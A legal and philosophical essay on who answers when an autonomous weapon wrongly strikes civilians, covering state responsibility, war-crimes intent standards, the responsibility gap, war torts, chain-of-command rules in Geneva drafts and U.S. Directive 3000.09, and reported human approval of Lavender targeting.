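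A critic could add that a weapon does not become unlawful just because it makes the law harder to enforce. Selling gloves is legal, for example, even though gloves can make burglaries harder to investigate. The comparison is imperfect because police do not supply the gloves, whereas a state chooses the weapons whose use it may later have to investigate. States must also perform their treaty obligations in good faith. A state that knowingly used a system in a way that left it unable to investigate credible allegations would arguably undermine its own duty to investigate.

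This good-faith argument is probably the best support for Bo and colleagues' conclusion, but it applies to few weapons. After most launches, there is a record of the orders, or at least people who remember them. A state could often solve the problem without changing the weapon, for example by naming the officer who must approve each mission and keeping a copy of the approval.

The 2021 study also gives two different end points for the trace. In one passage, effects must be traceable to "the specific individuals involved in the system's employment", but in its recommendations, consequences are to be traced to "an individual and/or a state". The United States could easily accept a rule that let the trace end at a state, since it already holds that states are responsible for everything their armed forces do. Bangladesh could not accept such a rule, because it wants investigators to be able to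 identify the individuals responsible for the gravest violations.

This reflects a disagreement about the purpose of humanitarian law. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two readings: an effects-based one, which lets militaries combine people and machines in any way that avoids unlawful effects, and one that requires people to make the necessary judgements themselves. They cite American, Israeli and Russian papers as examples of a focus on effects, although the United States also insists that only people bear legal duties. On the second reading, every lawful attack involves a human decision. Investigators could in principle trace the outcome to that decision, but they may lack the evidence to prove who made it.

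The United States is therefore right that no existing rule makes an attack unlawful merely because nobody can trace its outcome to a person. Tracing still matters under existing law, because Article 57 presupposes people who plan or decide upon attacks, and states must search for those who commit war crimes. The ICRC, whose reading of the rules on attacks is among the strictest, proposes a treaty ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, but it does not add "trace" to that list. The omission proves little, since the ICRC left accountability outside the scope of its paper. The ICRC wants a new treaty partly because states disagree about which limits the existing rules impose.

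## Who answers for an unlawful strike

International law can hold a state responsible for an unlawful strike, and can also hold a person criminally responsible if the strike was a war crime. A state may owe compensation even if nobody learns which soldier launched the weapon, but a criminal court needs a defendant and proof of what that person knew or intended.

### State responsibility

The general rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Lawyers widely regard them as customary law, which binds all states, even though the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

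An unlawful strike by a state's armed forces is usually easy to attribute to the state. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do in that capacity counts as the state's own conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The law of war has its own version of this rule in the fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which makes a warring party responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. If a munition came from one of an army's batteries, the claimant does not have to find out which captain approved the launch. Bo and colleagues describe this as a collective form of responsibility, which reflects the involvement of many people, at many stages, in carrying out a state's duties. The state answers for omissions by its planners, testers and operators alike.

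A claimant may not need to identify the individuals involved to establish a state's responsibility, as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) showed in its first case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn shipping. Albania's exclusive control of the area prevented Britain from collecting direct proof there, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference.

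A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct, but it is if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. A contractor that builds a target recognizer to a defence ministry's orders may meet this test, while a firm that sells the ministry a standard camera probably does not. The state would still be responsible for failing to review the finished weapon if it has a duty to review it. A state that supplies weapons to another state, knowing that the recipient will use them unlawfully, may also be responsible for assisting.

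Showing a breach is often harder. The rules on state responsibility do not themselves require fault, but the rule that the state allegedly broke may. As Bo and colleagues explain, the rule that civilians "shall not be the object of attack" may cover only deliberate attacks, whereas the wording of the ban on indiscriminate attacks contains no such limit. A state whose munition hits a bus by mistake might therefore break only the second rule, if its forces were indifferent to what the weapon would strike.

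The United States and Switzerland may disagree less about malfunctions than their statements suggest. In a 2021 paper, the United States wrote that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland wrote in 2017 that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" from autonomous weapons, including harm due to malfunction, but it did not specify there when a malfunction involves an unlawful act. The two positions would conflict only if Switzerland meant that a state breaks the law whenever its weapon causes civilians harm that is unlawful from the victims' point of view, however careful its forces were.

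A responsible state must stop any continuing unlawful conduct, offer assurances that it will not happen again where circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. After Uganda's occupation of part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct whether or not they had followed orders. In 2022 it set compensation at $325 million. The evidence did not allow an exact count of the dead, but the court still awarded compensation, using global sums within the range that the evidence supported.

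Victims can seldom use these rules themselves. The claimant is usually an injured state, although other states can invoke responsibility for breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Even then, a claim can take decades, and Congo won compensation more than twenty years after filing its case. The bus passengers' families would depend on their government to pursue a claim, unless a domestic or human rights court could hear their case.

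### What a war crime requires

A prosecutor must prove that a particular person carried out or took part in prohibited conduct, with the state of mind the crime requires. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that helping to cause the harm is not enough without intent, knowledge or, under some rules, recklessness.

Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, whether or not anyone is hurt. Bo and colleagues warn that opaque software could make it harder to prove the causal link that the protocol requires. This is less of a problem when a munition has plainly destroyed a bus, since investigators can use fragments and witnesses to establish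 what killed the passengers. The software's history matters more for explaining why the system targeted the bus.

Failures to act are harder to prosecute. Suppose the operator sees the bus on her screen in time to abort the attack and does nothing. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to perform a duty to act, but the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because its drafters could not agree on one. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although a court can treat it as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians.

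Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how closely the person's will is connected to the result:

- *Direct intent*: the operator wants to hit the bus.
- *Indirect intent*: she has another aim but is practically certain that the munition will hit the bus.
- *Recklessness*: she knows there is a serious risk and takes it without justification. Many European systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the result as likely and accepts it.
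- *Negligence*: she does not notice a risk that a careful person in her position would have noticed.

Under both treaties, either form of intent is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but negligence is not. Whether recklessness is enough is disputed, and recklessness is the state of mind most likely to matter for an unpredictable weapon.

### Galić and Article 30

Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker acts "wilfully". The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994 and whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians. In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. The appeals judges upheld this interpretation in 2006 and raised Galić's sentence from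 twenty years to life. The tribunal repeated the interpretation in later judgments, including that of Radovan Karadžić in 2016, and the ICRC reads the protocol the same way.

The Galić judgment supports prosecuting an autonomous weapon's operator less strongly than its wording suggests. The majority found that Galić had ordered a campaign against civilians, so the judges did not have to decide how much risk to civilians makes a genuine attack on a military target criminal. They also did not consider a weapon that selects targets after its user's last decision.

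Article 30 of the Rome Statute instead requires the accused to act with "intent and knowledge", unless another provision says otherwise. For a consequence, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Because the wording is "will" rather than "may", many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. The definition of the crime of attacking civilians includes the word "intentionally", and lawyers dispute whether this only repeats Article 30 or leaves room for *dolus eventualis*. An operator who took a known risk might therefore be guilty under the protocol, as the tribunal read it, but not at the ICC.

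National law can be stricter. Some states criminalize certain war crimes committed through negligence, and in the United States ordinary offences such as manslaughter can cover some negligent killings during a conflict. Soldiers in a regular army are immune from ordinary criminal law for acts of war, but only if those acts comply with IHL.

Courts assigned responsibility for the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 without identifying the person who fired. A missile shot the airliner down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher, although it could not establish who had fired the missile or exactly why. It found that the men had no combatant immunity. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing. Because the Dutch court applied ordinary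 murder law, however, the convictions are little guide to how a court would treat an officer with combatant immunity after a mistaken but lawful attack.

### Developers and programmers

Engineers may decide more about a strike than the crew that launches the weapon, since they choose the training data and define what counts as a troop carrier. If prosecuted, they would usually be charged as participants in someone else's crime. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime, including by providing the means, is guilty only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Customary law, as international tribunals have applied it, generally requires only that the person knew their act would assist the crime. An engineer who honestly believed that the recognizer worked would not be guilty under either test.

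Even a guilty engineer would be hard to convict. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and developers may finish their work years before the war begins, though this is less of an obstacle if they update the software during the fighting. A prosecutor would also have to show that one person's contribution had a substantial effect. That could be difficult because several teams or companies may have written the code for different purposes, and a commander may have changed the settings afterwards. Technical traceability would help, because version records can show who made which change, but it would not make up for a lack of knowledge or purpose.

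If the commander committed no crime, the engineer may not be guilty of assisting one. A developer who secretly trained a recognizer to attack buses might instead be guilty of the attack itself, having used the unsuspecting crew as an instrument. The attack would then be traceable to the developer's intent, not to anyone who launched the weapon.

### Four reasons a munition might hit a bus

Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition to attack troop carriers along a road, and it kills the passengers on a civilian bus. Investigators know which army launched the munition, but the legal result depends on why it selected the bus.

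*The operator intended it.* She set the target profile to match civilian buses. This is a war crime under both treaties, and anyone who knowingly ordered it is guilty too. Her state is also responsible, even if investigators cannot identify her and there is no conviction. Records could decide the criminal case, since she could blame the recognizer. A saved copy of the settings would contradict her, and might show her purpose more clearly than any evidence a rifle leaves behind. Without such records, she could still be convicted if, for example, a colleague heard her explain the plan.

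*The operator ignored a known risk.* Tests had shown that at dusk the recognizer mistakes one bus in ten for a troop carrier. The operator read the test report and still launched at dusk, on a road that buses use, when she could have waited until morning. On the Galić interpretation she may well be guilty. At the ICC much depends on how close the risk came to certainty. If the munition examines one bus, the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, far from practical certainty. If it examines twenty, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With fifty buses it is over 99 percent. A prosecutor could then argue that she knew a bus would be hit in the ordinary course of events, even though each error was unlikely.

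Her state is probably responsible for an indiscriminate attack whether or not any court convicts her. To convict her, prosecutors must trace the attack to her personally, and in particular prove that the warning reached her. An email or a signed briefing sheet would be better evidence of that than the munition's own log. If the testers never passed the report on, she lacked the knowledge that would make her reckless, and suspicion shifts to whoever withheld it.

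*The unit tested carelessly.* The testers never tested the recognizer on a civilian bus, and the operator relied in good faith on their certificate, as she was entitled to do. Neither she nor the testers committed a war crime under the two treaties, because negligence is not enough. Command responsibility does not apply either, because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. The testers may still face discipline or, in some countries, a charge such as negligent homicide.

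The state is the more promising defendant, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty to take precautions in attack extends back to programming and testing. A claimant could argue that the duty of constant care in military operations covers the whole process, or that whoever approved the attack should have asked what the tests included. If the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, the claimant could also argue that it failed to review the weapon adequately. The claimant could make these arguments without naming the careless tester, but they depend heavily on the test records. If the state has lost or withheld those records, a court might draw inferences against it, as the ICJ did with Albania.

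*Nobody could have foreseen the failure.* The unit tested the recognizer thoroughly, with many kinds of bus and in poor light, but an unusual combination of low sun, dust and a roof load made this bus look like a troop carrier. No one is criminally liable, because no one intended the result, knew of the risk or missed a risk that they should have noticed. On the American view, the state has broken no rule either. If a claimant established a breach, the state might plead *force majeure*, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond its control that make compliance materially impossible. Under the 2001 articles, a state cannot use that excuse if it assumed the risk of the event, and a state arguably assumes that risk when it fields a weapon that selects its own targets.

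Investigators can trace this strike to the operator, who decided to launch and can explain her decision, but that does not make her liable. Records would support her account. They also affect liability for the next strike, because once engineers have worked out why the recognizer failed, the same failure is foreseeable, and an operator who launches in the same conditions without a fix takes a known risk.

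### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had described the last case, or something like it, before the Geneva talks began. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that people are justly responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. We blame the person who lit a candle if it burns down the house in normal use, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

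Matthias then argues that this arrangement fails for learning machines. These machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. His example is a lift that uses trial and error to adapt to traffic in an office tower, and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Errors are part of how such a machine learns, so its designers cannot remove them all. Close supervision may also be impossible, because the machine may work too fast or use information that its operator lacks. He concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly responsible for some of what the machine does.

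He thought such machines were too useful to ban, and that moral practice and legislation would have to deal with the gap. His argument is narrower than people who cite it sometimes assume, because its central premise concerns machines that keep learning in use. A Harpy does not learn in use, and some governments told Bo and colleagues that they would never deploy weapons that do. A recognizer that stops learning before deployment is still hard to explain, but a force can test the version it will use.

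The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in his 2007 article *Killer Robots* and reached a stronger conclusion. Sparrow's argument has these steps:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who used it and the machine itself.
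3. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the system's limits, or if its autonomy means that they could not predict or control its choices.
4. The commander is not responsible if the machine chose its target in a way that the orders did not determine.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Since nobody can justly be held responsible, using such a weapon is wrong.

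This argument is close to the case for prohibiting weapons whose outcomes are not traceable to human agency, though Sparrow presented it as ethics, not as a reading of existing law. The argument also depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow accepted that commanders are responsible for smart weapons that only carry out their orders, and was concerned with future systems that would choose targets for reasons of their own. The fourth step is therefore the most open to challenge when the argument is applied to present weapons.

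### Commanders who accept the risk

One reply is that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon knowingly accepts the consequences, like someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin. Similarly, Matthias says that an operator who uses an ordinary machine as its maker specified signals acceptance of responsibility. The commander controls whether to launch the weapon, even if she does not control which bus its recognition system mistakes for a troop carrier.

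Matthias rejects a statistical answer because a high success rate does not guarantee that the machine will avoid error. This is true but does not seem decisive, because gunners also know only the spread of their shells, and we still hold them responsible for choosing to fire close to a school.

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that the practical task is to give commanders the predictability, training and discipline they need to rely on a system for which they are legally liable. Without these, commanders would not know what risk they were accepting.

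Accepting responsibility also does not make someone guilty of a crime. A commander may promise to answer for everything her weapons do, and her superiors may dismiss her if one of them hits a bus. But a criminal court should not convict her of attacking civilians if she took every reasonable precaution. The reply that a commander has accepted responsibility therefore works when the operator ignored a known risk, but not when the weapon malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen.

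### Accidents with ordinary weapons

A second group of critics accept that nobody may be to blame for such a failure, but deny that this is unique to autonomous weapons. Conventional bombs also malfunction, and pilots make reasonable mistakes. Matthias concedes the general point with the example of a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

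In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof writes that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap". States must make reparation for unlawful acts and individuals can face trial for war crimes, but nobody is liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however many civilians it affects. In August 2021, for instance, an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after military personnel watched an aid worker's car for hours, mistook it for a threat and selected it as the target. An Air Force inquiry found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

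This reply undermines the claim that an accident without a culprit is enough to make a weapon unlawful, since the same reasoning would prohibit most weapons. It is less effective against the claim that autonomous weapons will make such accidents more common. In an earlier article of the same title, Crootof (2016) relied on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems with closely interdependent parts will inevitably have accidents over a long enough period. She added that war makes accidents even more likely, because information is incomplete and an enemy is trying to interfere. But the theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and an autonomous weapon that errs less often than a tired pilot could reduce their number. Whether autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one weapon to another.

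### Paying without a culprit

Crootof's own answer is to make states pay. In the 2016 article, she argued that autonomous weapons are too useful to ban and will eventually do something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She thought it would be wrong to convict anybody in that situation. Criminal law prohibits moral wrongs, whereas tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, can regulate activities that are valuable but dangerous. Modern tort law developed in response to the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution. She proposed a counterpart for war, "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL for which a state is responsible, and argued for strict liability, under which the state would pay without proof of fault.

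The American position exposes a weakness in the 2016 proposal. If IHL binds only people and states, a machine cannot violate it. When a careful force's munition hits a bus because of an unforeseeable failure, the United States would call it an accident, not a violation, so a war tort would not apply. The 2022 version avoids this problem by also covering civilian harm from lawful acts. That makes it a proposal for new law about war in general, in which the nature of the weapon matters much less.

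Strict liability would remove most of the need to trace an outcome to a person. The families would have to show whose munition hit the bus, which requires only causal traceability. They would not have to prove what the operator knew or how the recognizer worked. The state would also have a financial reason to test its weapons well and keep enough records to find its own mistakes.

One serious doubt about automatic liability is whether states would accept it. Crootof notes that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Governments that resist a recommendation to keep logs are unlikely to accept automatic liability soon. In the meantime, many armed forces make voluntary *ex gratia* payments without admitting liability, so the families receive what the state chooses to give.

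The other doubt is whether compensation can achieve what punishment does. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that punishing individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty condemned, and helps to avoid collective blame. A rich state could treat compensation as a running cost. These are good reasons not to let payments replace trials when somebody is guilty. They are weaker when the failure was unforeseeable, because there is then no guilty party to condemn, and punishing a careful operator would mainly deter people from taking the job.

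### With and without a duty to trace

If the law required outcomes to be traceable to human agency, a state would break it by carrying out an untraceable strike, even if the strike killed only enemy soldiers or the state paid the victims in full. Nobody would need to show that the lack of a trace had let a guilty person escape. This requirement would matter most for strikes by several connected systems that no one properly understood, where a claimant must currently prove that a particular duty was breached.

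Such a rule would help the families less when the failure was unforeseeable, because the strike would be traced to an operator who did nothing wrong. If the rule required tracing the strike to someone who deserves blame, it would rule out every weapon that can fail without anyone being at fault, including ordinary bombs.

If the law does not require outcomes to be traceable to human agency, state responsibility and fault-based liability have to suffice. They cover the operator who meant to hit the bus and probably, at least outside the ICC, the one who ignored a known risk. Careless testers face only national law and discipline, and any claim against their state is contestable. The law gives victims of an unforeseeable failure no right to a remedy. The United States has acknowledged that such accidents are "sometimes tragic and unavoidable", and its position is consistent as long as it accepts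 that some of the victims will have no legal claim.

The American position also depends on investigators having enough evidence to tell the four causes apart. Those investigators usually work for the state whose weapon hit the bus.

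## What each position asks of the chain of command

The officials who approve a weapon, the lawyers who review it and the commanders who order its use stand between the state, which is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the operator, who is responsible for what she knowingly did. Both sides of the traceability dispute want autonomous weapons to stay within a responsible chain of command. They disagree about how much the people in that chain must understand, and about whether at least one of them must be able to answer for each strike.

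### Responsible command and command responsibility

Two doctrines in the law of war have confusingly similar names. *Responsible command* concerns how a party to a conflict organizes its forces. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to serve under a command responsible to that party for its subordinates' conduct, and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. *Command responsibility* makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

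Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command or control, to suppress and report those that happen, and to make sure their troops know the law. Under Article 86, superiors are liable for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures to stop or repress it even though they knew of it or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

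Article 28 of the Rome Statute is similar but has two standards of knowledge. A military commander is liable if she knew or "should have known" that her forces were committing crimes. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. This could matter for autonomous weapons because senior officials in a defence ministry are often civilians.

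A superior must also have had effective control over the people who committed the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, so high rank alone is not enough. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later. The majority found that the trial judges had not properly considered what a commander in another country could realistically have done.

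### Why a munition is not a subordinate

A loitering munition cannot count as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires a breach by a subordinate, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires crimes by the commander's forces, but a machine has no legal duties to breach and no state of mind that could make it guilty. The commander's duty to punish cannot apply to a faulty munition either, because she can ground it or send it back to the engineers but cannot discipline it or refer it to a prosecutor.

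The duty to prevent seems easier to adapt. A commander who keeps launching a munition after learning that it attacks buses resembles one who keeps sending a soldier on patrol after learning that he shoots civilians. But the first commander is directly responsible for each launch she orders, so the comparison isn't needed to hold her accountable. Judges at the International Criminal Court would also be wary of it, since Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

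Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the machine. If an operator sets a munition to attack civilian buses and her superior finds out and does nothing, he may be guilty even though he never touched the weapon. If he finds out afterwards, he must have her investigated. But the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. As machines take over tasks from soldiers, fewer subordinates may have a guilty state of mind, and there may be no crime for which a superior who ran a careless unit can be held responsible.

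Responsible command is easier to preserve when weapons become autonomous. An army can comply with Article 43 by placing every autonomous weapon under a disciplined unit with a commander. But that article concerns the structure of the force and does not specify who must decide on a particular strike or what that person must know.

### The phrase in the Geneva drafts

The GGE on LAWS describes the chain of command in three ways in its rolling text of December 2025. In the part on human judgement, states "should" operate the weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control", which includes having a human assess the legal obligations that apply. In the part on testing and training, states should instruct "those in the responsible chain of command and human operators". Only the part on accountability uses "must". It makes a "responsible chain of human command and control" one of the ways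 in which states must ensure individual accountability.

Stop Killer Robots responded in March 2026 that such chains "will and must always be human". Software can already assign targets to weapons, a job that staff officers used to do, so without the word "human" a state could claim that such software was a link in the chain.

In the September draft, the chair inserted "in" before "control" in the paragraph on training. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the personnel who control a system may differ from those in the broader chain of command. The United Kingdom asked him to restore "responsible chain of command and control", the more common term, and to mention operators specifically, because measures of control can apply at different points in the chain. The wording could affect contractors, such as a civilian engineer who adjusts a target recognizer during a campaign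 and so has some control over the weapon, but may take no orders from the commander who uses it.

Others were more concerned with how far back the chain should reach. Ukraine suggested that states could ensure individual accountability for developing and acquiring these weapons as well as for using them, though it thought the paragraph on legal reviews already covered this. IHLYI, an observer, wanted states to consider the people inside private companies who design, program, test or support the systems, according to the same United Nations transcript of 2 September. An earlier chair's summary was more specific about who carries out the law's requirements. It referred to responsible command and control "by human operators and commander" and required one of them to exercise judgement over the operational context, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

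In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states on the last day of the talks to keep the draft's reference to oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which it considered part of human control and judgement. Another United Nations transcript records that a delegation speaking in the final days also supported operating autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain. The group adopted its report on 4 September.

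In den Bosch described the result to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations.

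Turkey stated its reading of the text shortly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood "control and human judgment" not to require constant, direct human control over a weapon in every phase of its use. It also thought the text allowed a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorized earlier. On that reading, a state can treat the setting of those parameters, well before the strike, as the decisive human judgement.

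### Control spread over the life cycle

On 1 September the United Kingdom defended a broad view of control, in which armed forces control a weapon partly through orders and training and partly through design limits and tests of the equipment. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a larger set of controls, and that what matters is keeping human judgement to apply the law. According to the United Nations transcript, she warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the weapon's life cycle could make the group overlook some of the controls that keep attacks lawful.

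This is hard to dispute as a description of how armies work. A commander in the field cannot retrain a target recognizer, and a test engineer does not know which road the munition will patrol. A rule that covered only the moment of launch would leave out most of the decisions that determine what the weapon hits.

When control is divided among many people, each may have too little to be answerable for the outcome. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The engineer can say that the commander chose the road, the commander can say that she relied on the test certificate, and the official who approved the weapon can say that he never authorized that mission, and all three may be telling the truth. Mozambique told the group on 2 September that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. Bangladesh's fear that human involvement would become merely procedural concerns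 the same danger.

The British view does not have to lead there. A state can divide control among many people and still make one of them responsible for knowing how the parts fit together. For a network of sensors and launchers, that might be the officer who orders them connected. The British delegate spoke of a "legal agent" to whom the law is addressed, but she did not suggest that this agent must be one person. Senator Schiff's bill would settle the question for American forces by requiring the Pentagon to name an accountable commander.

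### Approval and judgement under Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The department's top policy official, its head of research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. Before a unit can field it, the policy official, the vice chairman and the head of acquisition must approve it. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask the operator for further input.

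This review is not required for semi-autonomous systems, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, or for supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

The directive's rules for the people who use the weapons are more general. According to the summary in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This does not require any of them to understand the whole system or to be the person to whom an outcome can be traced.

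In their article for the Lieber Institute, Mako and Al-Thani interpret the directive more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators can in practice understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that nobody supervises after launch, so "appropriate" judgement over such a weapon may consist only of the decision to launch it.

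The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The 2023 text applies until the department replaces it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, not strikes abroad.

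A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Hegseth, concerned that a hurried revision could weaken human judgement. He asked what safeguards would accompany any change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, proposed tightening the definitions and leaving the rest of the structure alone. CSIS wanted a larger change that would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The approval process would then better address the problem of the networked strike, because officials would have to examine how the parts behave together.

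### One munition and five people

Suppose an army adopts the loitering munition from the earlier example, whose recognizer at dusk misclassifies one bus in ten as a troop carrier. If the munition strikes a bus, whether anyone can be held accountable depends largely on who learned of that error rate and what they did about it.

The *approving official* sees it first. If outcomes must be traceable to a person, he has to know the conditions in which the recognizer fails, decide whether units may use it in those conditions, and make sure the restriction reaches them. Under Directive 3000.09 he would also examine the test results, but he would be deciding whether the design allows appropriate judgement and limits failures. He approves a type of weapon for years of use in places he cannot foresee, so he cannot be the person who judged this attack. He can still be responsible if he approved the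 munition without passing on the warning.

A *legal reviewer* would probably approve the munition on either view, because a unit can use it lawfully in an empty desert at noon, though she might attach a condition about dusk. A tracing rule would also require her to ask whether anyone who uses the weapon will be in a position to understand what it may hit. She would have to reject it if no one will, which might be true of a recognizer that depends on feeds from several other systems. The American review has no such test and covers only whether the law prohibits the weapon. Sari's article for EJIL: Talk! suggests that reviewers may have more work with or without a tracing rule, because under the GGE's broad definition, sensors and software that are not weapons themselves may need a legal review if they could feed into an attack.

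The two positions differ most over the commander. Under both, she would be at fault if she knew the error rate and launched the munition at dusk on a busy road without a good reason. If the warning never reached her, she may have done nothing wrong on the American view, and the person who failed to pass it on might be only a clerk who misfiled it. Supporters of tracing could reply that the army should not have launched the munition until someone with authority over the attack understood its main weaknesses, so her ignorance would be the army's failure even if she was blameless.

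The *mission planner* may have more influence than she does over what the munition encounters, since he sets the search area, the hours and the target profile. He can find out when the buses run, and he could avoid the known defect without changing the weapon by moving the mission from dusk to noon. The American position already requires him to take feasible precautions. A tracing rule would add that he, the commander or someone else must combine the test data with information about local traffic. The danger will go unnoticed, however careful everyone is, if the testers know only how the recognizer performs and the planner knows only what uses the road.

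The *operator* launches the munition and may watch its video feed. The United States would have her follow the rules of engagement and call off the attack where that is feasible. How much more she must do depends on the system. Mako and Al-Thani expect a defensive counter-drone weapon to need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. A tracing rule does not have to make her the answerable person, and doing so would be unfair if she had twenty minutes' notice and no access to the test report, since she would then have the least influence over the result. She does need enough information to recognize a bus and enough authority to stop the attack.

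The tracing position is therefore stricter about what people know than about their rank. It can accept the same five jobs as the American system, provided that someone in one of them knows how the weapon's weaknesses relate to the place and time of the attack. Critics could object that this is only good staff work, which the American duty of care already requires, and often they would be right. But if everyone has taken reasonable care and each person still has only part of that knowledge, the United States would treat the attack as lawful even though it would violate a strict tracing rule.

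### Lavender and approval in twenty seconds

Each of these people could also sign a form without exercising any judgement. The best-known allegations of this kind concern Lavender, the Israeli software that recommended people in Gaza as targets. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but it is a useful test because its use formally included the human approval that many states want for such weapons.

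In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said officers normally spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

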